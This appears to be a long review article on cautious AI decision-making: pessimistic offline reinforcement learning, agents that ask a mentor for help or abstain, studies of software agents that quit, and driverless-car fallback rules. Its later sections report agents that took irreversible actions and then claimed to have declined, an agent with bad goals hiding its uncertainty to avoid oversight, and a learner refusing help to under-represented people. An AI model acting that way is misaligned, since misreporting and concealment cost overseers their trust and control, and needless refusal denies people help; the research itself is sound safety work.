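### What the data have to cover

Suppose every interval contains the true average. The pessimist's chosen action is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound. So the pessimist loses at most the gap between the best action's true value and that action's lower bound. If A is the best action, the loss is at most 0.27, however poor the records for the other actions are. A greedy learner's guarantee depends on the worst estimate among all the actions.

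For tasks with many steps, theorists measure coverage by taking each combination of situation and action and dividing its frequency under the policy by its frequency in the data. The largest ratio is the policy's coverage coefficient, C. If a policy spends 10% of its time reversing out of closed streets, and such reversing makes up 1% of the data, C is at least 10. In the bounds that Jiang and Xie present, the error grows with √(C/n), where n is the number of records, so a coefficient of 10 raises the error bound as much as losing nine tenths of the records would. If the policy needs an action that never appears in the data, C is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions.

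Without pessimism, the standard guarantees require the data to cover every policy the learner might consider. Jiang and Xie show how demanding this is with a branching tree in which each path is a policy. Two choices at each of 20 steps give about a million paths, and at least one of them will have a coverage coefficient of a million or more, whatever the data. A pessimistic learner needs data that cover only one good policy, and given enough records, it will do nearly as well as that policy.

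No single person needs to have followed that policy. If one driver handles junctions well and another handles motorways well, their combined logs can cover a policy that handles both well. But Che stresses that there is no guarantee of doing better than the best policy the data contain.

These guarantees become harder to apply when a neural network replaces the table of counts, as it must in a car that never sees exactly the same scene twice. Jiang and Xie recount a 1996 result in which the estimates diverge even with unlimited data and a model that can represent the true values exactly. Guarantees therefore usually also require Bellman completeness, which means that updating any value function the network can represent gives another that it can represent. Enlarging the network may break this condition, because each added function also needs an update that the network can represent.

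According to Che, the best current results for pessimistic learning assume both completeness and coverage of one good policy, and being able to represent one good policy's values is known not to be enough. Steier adds that engineers can rarely check completeness, and that theorists still understand little about what happens when the model's assumptions are wrong. The theory gives a good reason to expect pessimism to help, but a manufacturer couldn't use it to certify a car.

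### Three ways to build the penalty

The most direct method is to compute a lower bound. Since counting is impossible in large problems, Jiang and Xie describe a learner that keeps every value function roughly consistent with the records and judges each policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it. Cohen and Hutter's agent does something similar with world-models. A version that needs less computation trains two networks and uses the lower of their estimates. Che points out that the lower of two numbers equals their average minus half their difference, so disagreement between the networks acts as the penalty.

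Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies pessimism without measuring uncertainty. During training it minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the usual error between the Q-values and their targets, calculated on recorded actions. The second is α times the average Q-value of actions that the policy might choose, so minimising it lowers those values. The error term limits how far a recorded action's value can fall, because moving the value away from its target raises the error, but it sets no such limit for unrecorded actions.

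In a problem small enough for a table, setting the derivative to zero shows that each value ends up below its target by

α × (how often the policy would choose the action) / (how often the data contain it).

In the example of actions A and B, if α = 0.05 and the policy would choose each action half the time, A loses 0.03 because it makes up 100 of the 104 records, while B loses 0.65 because it makes up only 4. Their values become 0.67 and 0.25, so the learner takes A. With 10,000 records of A and 400 of B, the subtraction would be the same, because it depends on each action's share of the records and not on the counts. Yet Hoeffding's lower bounds would be 0.69 for A and 0.83 for B, so a learner that used them would switch to B. Designers can lower α as data accumulate, but they have to choose its value. Che ranks conservative Q-learning among the best-performing offline methods, but notes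 that it does not confine its estimates to the small region of likely values that the theory calls for.

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, puts the pessimism in a learned world-model. It trains an ensemble on the records and treats an action as unknown if the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the model used for planning, every unknown action leads to a terminal state with a very low reward, so the agent avoids such actions when it plans in the usual way. The twin world in the precedent theorem works similarly, with reward stopping after the first unprecedented event. But the twin is on Cohen and Hutter's list by construction, whereas MOReL works only if its models' predictions differ in unfamiliar situations, which a later section examines.

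### Safe behaviour from the wrong rewards

Pessimism can have an unintended effect. In 2023, Li, Misra and colleagues reported in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline learners often behave well even when the rewards in their data are wrong. They replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. They then trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms, on tasks that included simulated walking robots and robot arms.

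The hopper is a one-legged robot that must move forward as fast as possible without falling. The half-cheetah is a two-legged runner. The table gives scores for ATAC, one of the study's two provably pessimistic algorithms. An expert scores about 100.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Trained on true rewards | Trained on zeros | Trained on negated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one middling policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
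| Hopper, many different policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, middling and expert policies | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |

In the first row, agents trained on useless or inverted rewards did better than those trained on the correct ones. The hopper in the recorded data stayed up for 457 steps on average, while the agent trained with every reward set to zero lasted almost the full 1,000.

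This happens because recording stops when the hopper falls, and Li and colleagues removed the final moment of each fall from the datasets with altered rewards. Whatever follows a stumble is therefore missing, and a pessimistic agent assumes the worst about it. To stay among recorded situations for 1,000 steps, the agent has to keep hopping. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of collecting as much of the recorded reward as possible without leaving the data. Their proof covers MOReL and several other algorithms.

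Survival leads to good performance only if the data have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias. Roughly, this means that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the recorded rewards must also do well on the true ones. Data from an optimal policy qualify, because the only way to stay within them is to copy that policy. Data from poor policies can qualify too, if someone cuts the bad attempts short. The other rows of the table show the effect of a weak bias. When the hopper's data come from many different policies, it can stay within them in many ways, some of them slow. The half-cheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, so staying within them doesn't indicate how fast a policy runs. More varied data can therefore do harm if the rewards are unreliable.

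The results also depend on the algorithm. On medium-quality data from a two-legged walker, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true rewards and 2.0 with all rewards set to zero, while ATAC scored 86.8 and 76.6. For four of the five algorithms, Li and colleagues tried several settings on each dataset and kept whichever scored best on the true task. This is a weakness in the design, because an engineer with only the wrong rewards couldn't choose settings that way.

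They also tested safety directly, on 16 datasets in which some steps carry a cost for dangerous behaviour. They deleted those steps and trained on the rest. ATAC kept within the cost limit on 9 of the 16, although it had no safety term. Specialised safety algorithms met the limit on only 7, even when the best one was picked for each dataset. But on two of the tasks that ATAC failed, its cost was more than five times the limit, so removing dangerous examples does not guarantee safe behaviour.

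A test fleet's logs might have the right kind of bias. If a safety driver takes over whenever the car is about to do something dangerous, and recording stops there, then a policy that stays within the data rarely needs the safety driver to intervene. This protects against provoked novelty, where the car could have stayed with what it knew. It offers less protection when a burst water main puts a barrier in the car's way, because the theorem assumes that some policy can stay within the data, and in that situation there may be no such policy.

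### A driving policy trained on simulated crashes

*Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025) applies offline learning to a car that steers from camera images alone. Noguchi and Yamamoto ran existing driving models with added random noise in a simulator built from real street recordings, and logged the results, including crashes. A new policy learned from these logs to choose among 4,096 possible paths. It lost 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road or route, and a little for straying from expert driving.

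They kept the policy close to trusted behaviour, a related alternative to penalising uncertainty. The logged driving was not trustworthy, so they built a "pseudo-expert". For each position of the car, they blended the two nearest stretches of real human driving and picked the available path most like the result. During training, the policy was penalised for departing from that path.

They started from VADv2, a network trained by imitation. They tested the policies on 137 ordinary scenes and on 20 staged hazards, in which another vehicle cut in, approached head-on or blocked the lane.

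| Training method | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, staged hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (VADv2) | 73.0% | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Imitation of the pseudo-expert | 66.4% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Offline learning, close to the logged drivers | 69.3% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| Offline learning, close to the pseudo-expert | 51.1% | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| The same, with random driving in the data | 35.8% | 72.0% | 74.7% |

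The fourth row is the main result. Another imitation model, UniAD, completed slightly more of its routes (57.4%) but crashed in 83.0% of the hazards. In a separate run without the pseudo-expert term, the offline learner crashed in 87.3% of the hazards and completed 21.6% of its routes. We would expect this kind of failure from a learner that overestimates the value of actions.

The policy in the third row had the fewest collisions in the hazards, but it completed only 16% of its routes and still crashed in more than two thirds of ordinary scenes, which complicates the case for caution. When Noguchi and Yamamoto doubled the penalty for crashes from 10 to 20 points, route completion fell from 46.5% to 34.5%, and collisions in the hazards rose from 28.1% to 37.2%.

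The mix of logged drivers changed how the policy behaved in emergencies. When the data included random driving, the policy kept going and crashed. Noguchi and Yamamoto suspect that going straight looked good compared with so many random swerves, whereas in more uniform data the common actions were the ones that preceded crashes, so the policy learned to stop. They haven't tested this explanation. Even the main policy crashed in half of the ordinary scenes, so the study is evidence about training methods, not about a roadworthy car.

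### Sepsis treatment from hospital records

In medicine, the recorded decisions were mostly sensible. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Every four hours, its policy chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The policy receives a higher reward when a standard score of organ failure is lower, and it must keep blood oxygen and urine output above set limits.

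Yan and colleagues object that conservative Q-learning discourages unusual treatments but doesn't stop a series of common treatments from leading to a patient condition that the records don't contain. Their method, OGSRL, therefore adds a "guardian", a classifier that learns which combinations of patient condition and treatment the records support. The planner may use only policies that, according to a learned world-model, seldom stray from those combinations over the whole course of treatment. Yan and colleagues prove that such a policy probably stays within the data, but the proof concerns one type of classifier, and the experiments used an approximation to it.

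They compared the full method with seven alternatives, including conservative Q-learning and versions of several methods with and without the guardian. The guardian made the largest difference to planners that used a learned world-model. Without it, two such planners almost never agreed with the doctors and earned mean rewards of 7.4 and 7.7, against 73.5 for the doctors' own decisions. With it, they earned 112.3 and 111.0. The planner that earned 111.0 was the full method, which also had the limits on oxygen and urine output. It agreed with the doctors 55% of the time.

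The study's main result is an estimated mortality of 1.38% for the full method, compared with 6.32% for the doctors and 4.86% for conservative Q-learning. That would be a 78% reduction from the doctors' figure, but these are projections from records, and no patient received the policy's treatment. The study's measures also conflict. Adding the guardian to conservative Q-learning raised the mean reward from 93.3 to 110.3 but also raised estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%, so at least one of the two measures must be a poor guide to how patients would fare.

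Hidden causes are a further problem, and pessimism doesn't address them. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that choices in observational data are often related to unrecorded factors that also affect the outcome. If doctors give more of the blood-pressure drug to patients who look worse at the bedside, and nobody records how they look, the drug will seem more harmful than it is. Collecting another 18,000 stays would shrink the penalty Γ without removing this error, because Γ measures only how few records there are.

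### What the policy inherits from people

In offline learning, pessimism favours what people have often done, which is only sometimes safe. If most drivers in a log roll slowly through stop signs, the log covers that behaviour well, so the penalty for it is close to zero. Hard swerves are rare in the log because drivers seldom need them, so the penalty for swerving is high even when a swerve is the right response.

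Pessimism can also preserve unfairness. Li and colleagues warn that a learner with a survival instinct can pick up racial or gender bias from its data, and that relabelling the rewards may not remove it, because such learners partly ignore rewards. Pessimism can also disadvantage the people who appear least often in the data. A care robot with few records of heavier residents would subtract a larger penalty from the estimated value of every way of lifting them, and might refuse to help them more often than it refuses others.

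Some records mislead for reasons unrelated to anyone's habits. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose data include times when someone put it on a shelf. The robot can never get there by itself, but the learner doesn't account for this, so the entries distort its value estimates. Using only complete runs by a real policy avoids the problem.

Steier recommends estimating coverage before using a learned policy. If coverage is poor, the developer should report a range for how well the policy might perform and delay deployment until there are more data. A manufacturer can follow this advice for every situation it thinks to check, but a car already on the road may meet a situation that nobody checked.

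## The case for handing over or stopping

Plaut argues that a car in a situation nobody checked should recognise that the situation is unfamiliar, ask a person for help, and act cautiously until help arrives, either by doing nothing or by switching to a fallback. Plaut's agent only has to notice that its experience no longer covers the case, which is less demanding than estimating how badly each option might turn out, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent must.

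### Why more training or constant supervision may not be enough

Plaut expects broader training to help, but it can't remove the problem because no training set covers everything. Better generalisation can't remove it either, because some data, like the coffee-making robot's, don't determine the right answer.

A manufacturer could instead have someone watch each machine and block its mistakes. That becomes impractical as the number of machines grows, and a person may be too slow to check every action, since a car at 50 km/h, for example, covers almost 14 metres per second. Another AI system could keep up, but it might also fail in unfamiliar situations. Plaut therefore wants the agent to decide when it needs supervision, so that one person can oversee many agents.

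These arguments show that each alternative is insufficient alone, but it may still help. A car with broader training, for example, will need to ask for help less often. The objection to AI supervisors also applies to Plaut's proposal, because an agent usually has to learn what counts as unfamiliar and can learn this badly. In his group's video-game tests, methods for deciding when to ask had moderate success at best.

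Plaut answers two other objections. The first is that an agent with bad goals would hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. He agrees, and offers the method as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent later. If designers leave the agent unsure of its true objective, it has a reason to ask, because the answer tells it more about that objective. The second objection is that requests could overwhelm the people who answer them. Plaut thinks nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision, but he expects commercial pressure to override this advice, so he also studies caution without a mentor.

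### Multiplying the chances of safety

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, state the proposal as a mathematical problem. In each round, the agent observes a situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, whose action it then takes. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run.

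A small risk in each round lowers the product of the payoffs much more than their average. If each round is 99.9% safe, the average payoff is 0.999, but the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To have a 95% chance of getting through all 1,000, the agent has to keep the risk in each round to about 1 in 20,000.

Most learning theory only requires the average shortfall per round to shrink towards zero. Suppose an agent runs for T rounds, with a 1/√T risk of failure in each. The risk per round is 1% over 10,000 rounds and 0.1% over a million, so the agent passes the usual test. Yet its chance of getting through the shorter run is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and its chance of getting through the longer one is even smaller. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through the whole run minus the agent's. They want this total, not just the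 average per round, to approach zero as runs get longer.

The agent never observes the payoffs. A driver who crosses a junction safely learns that no crash happened, but not how likely one was. All the agent's information comes from what the mentor does when asked, so it needs some way to apply an answer from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

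|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action in x, and L is a constant. Copying the mentor's action from a similar situation therefore lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe only slightly, if at all. Suppose only the width of a gap matters and L is 0.1 per metre. If the mentor drove through a gap of 3.0 metres, copying that decision at 2.9 metres lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01 compared with the mentor's own choice at 2.9 metres.

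### When the agent can stop asking

Even with local generalisation, an agent can't always become independent safely. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of requests for help grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then in the worst case the agent's regret approaches 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

Their proof builds a world in which small risks add up. Every situation is a point on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss has decided which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other carries a small risk, which peaks at 1 in 20,000 in the middle of the section and falls to zero at the edges. Asking about one section reveals nothing about the others.

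Suppose the agent faces a million rounds and asks for help 1,000 times. It learns the answer in at most a tenth of the 10,000 sections and guesses in the rest, where half of its guesses are wrong. The average risk per guess is only 1 in 80,000, but the agent makes about 900,000 guesses, so its chance of surviving is roughly 1 in 77,000. With a million sections the agent would usually survive, because each wrong guess would carry a hundredth of the risk. The proof therefore uses more sections than there are requests for help, but fewer than there are rounds.

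This mentor's answers follow no pattern, so no agent can learn them from a few examples. For their positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. A class's VC dimension, one measure of how hard it is to learn, is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. The class of rules "brake if the gap ahead is shorter than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for the longer of two gaps but not for the shorter. The result holds if the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't cluster too tightly. It also holds for arbitrary sequences of situations if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

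Under the algorithm, the agent gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers, which keeps the number of mistakes small. Before acting, the agent also looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor took the action it now proposes. If even that situation is too different, the agent asks again. Any mistake therefore happens in a situation similar to one where the mentor took the same action, so local generalisation limits the harm.

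The car at the barrier may have asked the mentor about many closed streets, and the mentor reversed each time. If the car now proposes to drive through the gap, it asks again, because those answers aren't precedents for something the mentor never did.

Plaut and colleagues prove that both the total regret and the share of rounds spent asking approach zero as runs get longer. An agent with a longer run ahead of it therefore has to be stricter from the start about what it treats as familiar. In their later version of the algorithm, if one number describes each situation, an agent that will run for 1,000 rounds treats anything within about 0.03 of a precedent as familiar, while for a million rounds the limit is 0.001.

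### When actions have lasting effects

In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of situations, whatever the agent does. On a real road, a car that turns into the wrong street faces different situations from then on. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the theory to cover this. Plaut and colleagues let the mentor and the agent run separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. In the earlier puzzle, if the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret over 1,000 steps is 999, whereas Hutter's scoring would count only one error.

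The proof divides the agent's shortfall into the part that comes from reaching worse situations than the mentor would have and the part that comes from choosing worse actions once there. To bound the first part, Plaut and colleagues extend local generalisation to cover what happens next, so that copying the mentor's answer from a similar situation changes the probabilities of the possible next situations only slightly. They also use the fact that the agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them. The safety guarantee therefore holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the assumption, including one that counts drifting away from the situations the mentor would have reached as a catastrophe.

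From this they prove that an algorithm's reward regret over T steps is at most T + 1 times its bound on catastrophe regret. If the algorithm keeps the total extra risk of catastrophe below 0.001 over 10,000 steps, it loses at most about 10 of a possible 10,000 units of reward.

Under the final theorem, both regret and the number of requests are sublinear, meaning they grow more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if an agent makes 100 requests in 10,000 steps and 1,000 requests in a million steps, its request rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. Sublinear regret is again the usual test from learning theory, so the total loss may keep growing.

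How quickly the rate falls depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The bound on requests grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Leaving out constant factors, it gives these figures for a run of a million steps:

| Dimensions | Requests for help | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, a run would need about 10⁴⁴ steps for the share to fall to 1%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting with recorded experience would help considerably, because the agent would not have to learn everything by asking. Still, Cohen and Hutter's results contain no finite bounds, and earlier bounds for agents that ask for help in irreversible environments assumed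 a finite number of situations.

Local generalisation is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Plaut and colleagues give the example of an X-ray, where spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a good description of the two spots would place them far apart. The agent has to measure distances in this description perfectly, though it doesn't have to construct the description itself. Measuring them perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

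No measure of similarity can distinguish two situations that produce the same data, which is also a problem for the care robot, whose sensors can't reveal a broken hip. The theory excludes this case with the assumption that the agent observes everything relevant about its situation.

### Abstaining when nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor. Their agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations, and in each round it either follows that policy or abstains. When it abstains, it earns zero and learns nothing, because it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted.

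In one model, unfamiliarity is the distance from a typical training situation, and the reward for acting is assumed to change by at most L per unit of distance. If acting is worth 0.5 in the typical situation and L is 1, it could be worth as little as −9.5 at a distance of 10. If extremely distant situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in its first round can have infinite expected regret.

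The algorithm therefore draws a ball around the typical situation and always abstains outside it, where it assumes the worst. It divides the inside of the ball into small boxes and acts in each one until it has evidence of harm there. It takes the average reward so far in the box and adds one margin for luck and another for variation within the box. If the total is below zero, it permanently stops acting in that box. For example, an average of −0.5 with margins of 0.3 and 0.1 gives −0.1, so it stops. After only a few tries, the margin for luck might be 0.8 and the total 0.4, so it would carry on.

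Liaw and Plaut prove that regret is sublinear if each situation is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. Their agent abstains in remote situations, even when acting would have been better. It treats a situation as remote if it lies outside a ball whose radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, which is 6.9 for 1,000 rounds and 13.8 for a million. If the share of situations beyond a distance r falls only as 1/r, about 7% of rounds lie outside the ball even in a run of a million.

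The ball doesn't expand as the agent learns. Liaw and Plaut suggest that good results in one box could justify exploring just beyond it, but leave this to future work. An agent with a longer run ahead of it does get a larger ball and can explore more boldly, whereas an agent with a mentor has to be stricter in a longer run. Liaw and Plaut allow the larger ball because they add rewards up, so a longer run can absorb a larger loss. They acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in every run, since some run is always long enough to make up for it. Treating losses this way is reasonable when the damage can be repaired, as with a dented bumper, but not when someone could die.

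### Software agents that may quit

Experiments with language models test a simpler version of the idea. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks that involved software tools for banking, health records, door locks and similar uses. Another language model simulated the tools. The requests were harmless but left out important details. In one example, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

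Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions. The standard instructions didn't mention quitting, and the second set added only that the agent could quit at any time. The third required it to quit in certain circumstances, such as when it couldn't rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. A researcher who knew nothing about the tasks wrote the third set.

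A language model then scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Merely allowing agents to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average, while telling them when to quit raised it by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by 0.01 and 0.03 respectively. The averages hide large differences between models, as these results for the third set of instructions show:

| Model | Safety, standard instructions | Safety, told when to quit | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
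|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | −0.13 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

The small loss of helpfulness is less reassuring than it looks, because most models scored only about 1 or less under the standard instructions and their scores had little room to fall. The experiment also can't show how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work, because every task contained a gap or a danger and the simulator was designed to make failures more likely.

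The study also lacks a control condition. Plaut notes that the improvement might come from reminding agents to be careful rather than from the option to quit. His group plans to add instructions that stress safety without mentioning quitting. The existing results hint that quitting isn't the whole explanation. Llama 3.3 70B never quit when told only that it could, yet its safety score rose from 0.27 to 0.37. A change in wording, or chance, can evidently move scores by that much, but neither seems likely to explain all of Claude 4 Sonnet's gain of 1.2 points.

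*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing ordinary tasks by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task, while the other is nearly identical but has a single change that means the agent should refuse or ask. The agent scores only if it gets both right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random whether to act scores at most 25%. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but abstained correctly in only 59.1% of the others.

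The failures show that an agent can recognise a problem and still not stop in time. In 74% of the failures to abstain where the reason to stop emerged during the work, the agent had already received the relevant information. In 2.6% of all runs where it should have abstained, the agent took the critical action or delivered the result and then reported that it had declined. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. The models were also no better at abstaining from tasks that would change something than from requests for information. An agent has to hand over before it takes a step it can't undo, such as driving a car onto a level crossing whose exit is blocked.

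### Written limits for driverless cars

Vehicle engineers had a version of this approach well before these experiments. Their standard vocabulary comes from J3016, a document from the engineering association SAE International. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its designers intend it to work. If the vehicle is about to leave that domain, or part of the system fails, someone or something has to perform the fallback.

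J3016 defines levels of automation partly by who performs the fallback. At level 3, a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over when the system asks. At level 4, the system must perform the fallback itself and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, the vehicle may stop in its lane or move out of traffic first. In Plaut's terms, level 3 relies on a mentor and level 4 on a fallback.

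International rules now build on these ideas. A United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new text, UN Regulation 185, covers vehicles including cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to take effect about a month after adoption.

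The regulation requires an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also record safety data and keep monitoring performance after deployment. The regulation leaves much of the detail to each manufacturer's safety case, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

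The fallback requirements were among the last parts to change before adoption. A GlobalAutoRegs entry shows a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one annex table. The newer phrase is a weaker claim, since a stop can reduce the danger without minimising it.

Written limits have clear advantages over learned caution. An inspector can read them, test a vehicle against them and hold the manufacturer responsible for breaches. A car can obey many of them without a general ability to recognise unfamiliar situations, because it can check its speed, its position on the map and the rain on its windscreen.

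But a written limit covers only the conditions its writers thought of. The water main may burst under a mapped city street, in dry weather, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. Every condition on the list is met, yet the car has never encountered anything like the van and the plastic barrier. A list can also be too strict and keep a car off the road in light rain that it would have handled well. A car that has learned caution could respond to the barrier even if nobody had listed barriers. But nobody can tell from inspecting a neural network in which situations it will ask for help, and retraining may change those situations without anyone noticing.

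A manufacturer can combine an operational design domain with learned caution, much as Liaw and Plaut's algorithm learns inside a boundary that it never crosses. The domain would limit where the car may drive, and learned caution would determine when it asks for help within those limits. Both would lead to the same fallback, which would have to work even when the car can't interpret its surroundings.

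### A good mentor and a safe place to stop

Handing over helps only if the mentor is right. The theorems guarantee that the agent will do almost as well as its mentor, so if the mentor has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe, an agent with no regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues therefore want high-stakes systems to have a mentor who is almost always safe. Where no such mentor exists, they suggest it may be better to avoid the application altogether. Someone who knows how to drive may still be a poor remote mentor for a car if its cameras don't show a trench ahead.

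The mentor also has to be available. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each needs help 1% of the time. On average, ten people will be busy helping them. If a storm floods the streets and that figure rises to 20%, the company needs 200 people. A single event can often put many cars in unfamiliar situations at once, so the average rate of requests is a poor guide to how many people a fleet needs on call.

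The mentor's response time also matters. In the theorems, the mentor's answer arrives before the agent has to act. On the road, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 140 metres in the ten seconds a remote operator might take to understand a scene. The car therefore has to start slowing down or pulling over before it gets an answer, so it needs a good fallback even if its mentor is excellent.

Finally, the fallback has to be safe where the agent uses it. Liaw and Plaut treat it as a harmless zero, which fits stopping in a quiet side street but not in a tunnel. The care robot could stay still and call for help, but that is safe only if someone comes soon. When waiting is also dangerous, the agent can't choose between bad options just by knowing that the situation is unfamiliar. It needs a further rule, such as pessimism.

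## The case for learning from unfamiliar situations

A car that reverses away from every closed street never finds out which ones it could have driven along. Its caution also affects later cars that learn from the fleet's records, because cautious cars mostly record cautious driving. Ni and colleagues warn that methods which avoid whatever their data lack can trap a system into repeating limited past behaviour. Such a system also keeps the faults of those it learned from, because the records lack the evidence that another way is better.

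An agent cannot always stay in familiar situations. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* that a policy's small errors add up until the car is in a position it never met in training. Logs of good driving contain few recoveries from such positions, so a car trained only on those logs is poorly prepared to recover when it most needs that skill.

### Averaging over possible worlds

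Ni and colleagues begin, as Cohen and Hutter do, with a posterior over the world-models that fit the agent's data. Let J(π, m) be the discounted reward that policy π would earn in world-model m. Ni and colleagues choose the policy with the highest average J(π, m), weighted by the posterior, rather than judging each policy by its lowest J(π, m).

Their policy also bases each action on everything that has happened so far in the episode, so it can adapt without retraining. To train it, they approximate the posterior with an ensemble of 100 models. Each simulated episode takes place in one randomly chosen model, and the policy has to infer from experience what kind of environment it is in. It gets the most reward by trying something early, observing the result and adjusting.

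In the slot-machine example, the familiar arm pays out half the time and the agent has 100 pulls. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, a conservative agent never tries the second arm, even if that arm would pay every time. The Bayesian agent earns slightly less than the conservative one if the second arm is worse, and much more if it is clearly better.

Suppose the second arm's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that pulls it ten times and then stays with whichever arm looks better will average about 60 payouts, compared with 50 for an agent that always pulls the first arm. If the second arm never pays, the agent loses about five payouts by trying it. The experiment is well worth running because no pull can do lasting harm.

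Dropping the penalty brings back the problem of flukes, since nothing holds down the estimated value of untried actions. Most methods simulate only a few steps ahead and then add a learned estimate of all later reward, and the overestimates cause harm through that learned estimate. Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, often simulates hundreds of steps, so the estimate matters less. If reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after five steps and less than 1% after 500.

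Errors in the world-model also build up over a long imagined run. NEUBAY therefore ends a run when the ensemble disagrees more than it does anywhere in the recorded data. So even this algorithm limits the length of imagined runs when uncertainty is high, but it leaves the agent free to act beyond the data.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from simulated robots. The table compares its average scores with those of the best conservative method that also uses a learned world-model.

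| Task | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping robots (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| The same robots, narrower data (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot arm handling objects (Adroit) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY is behind on all four averages, though each method it is compared with in the table is the best of many. It set a new record on seven datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate variety, but on only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour that covered few situations.

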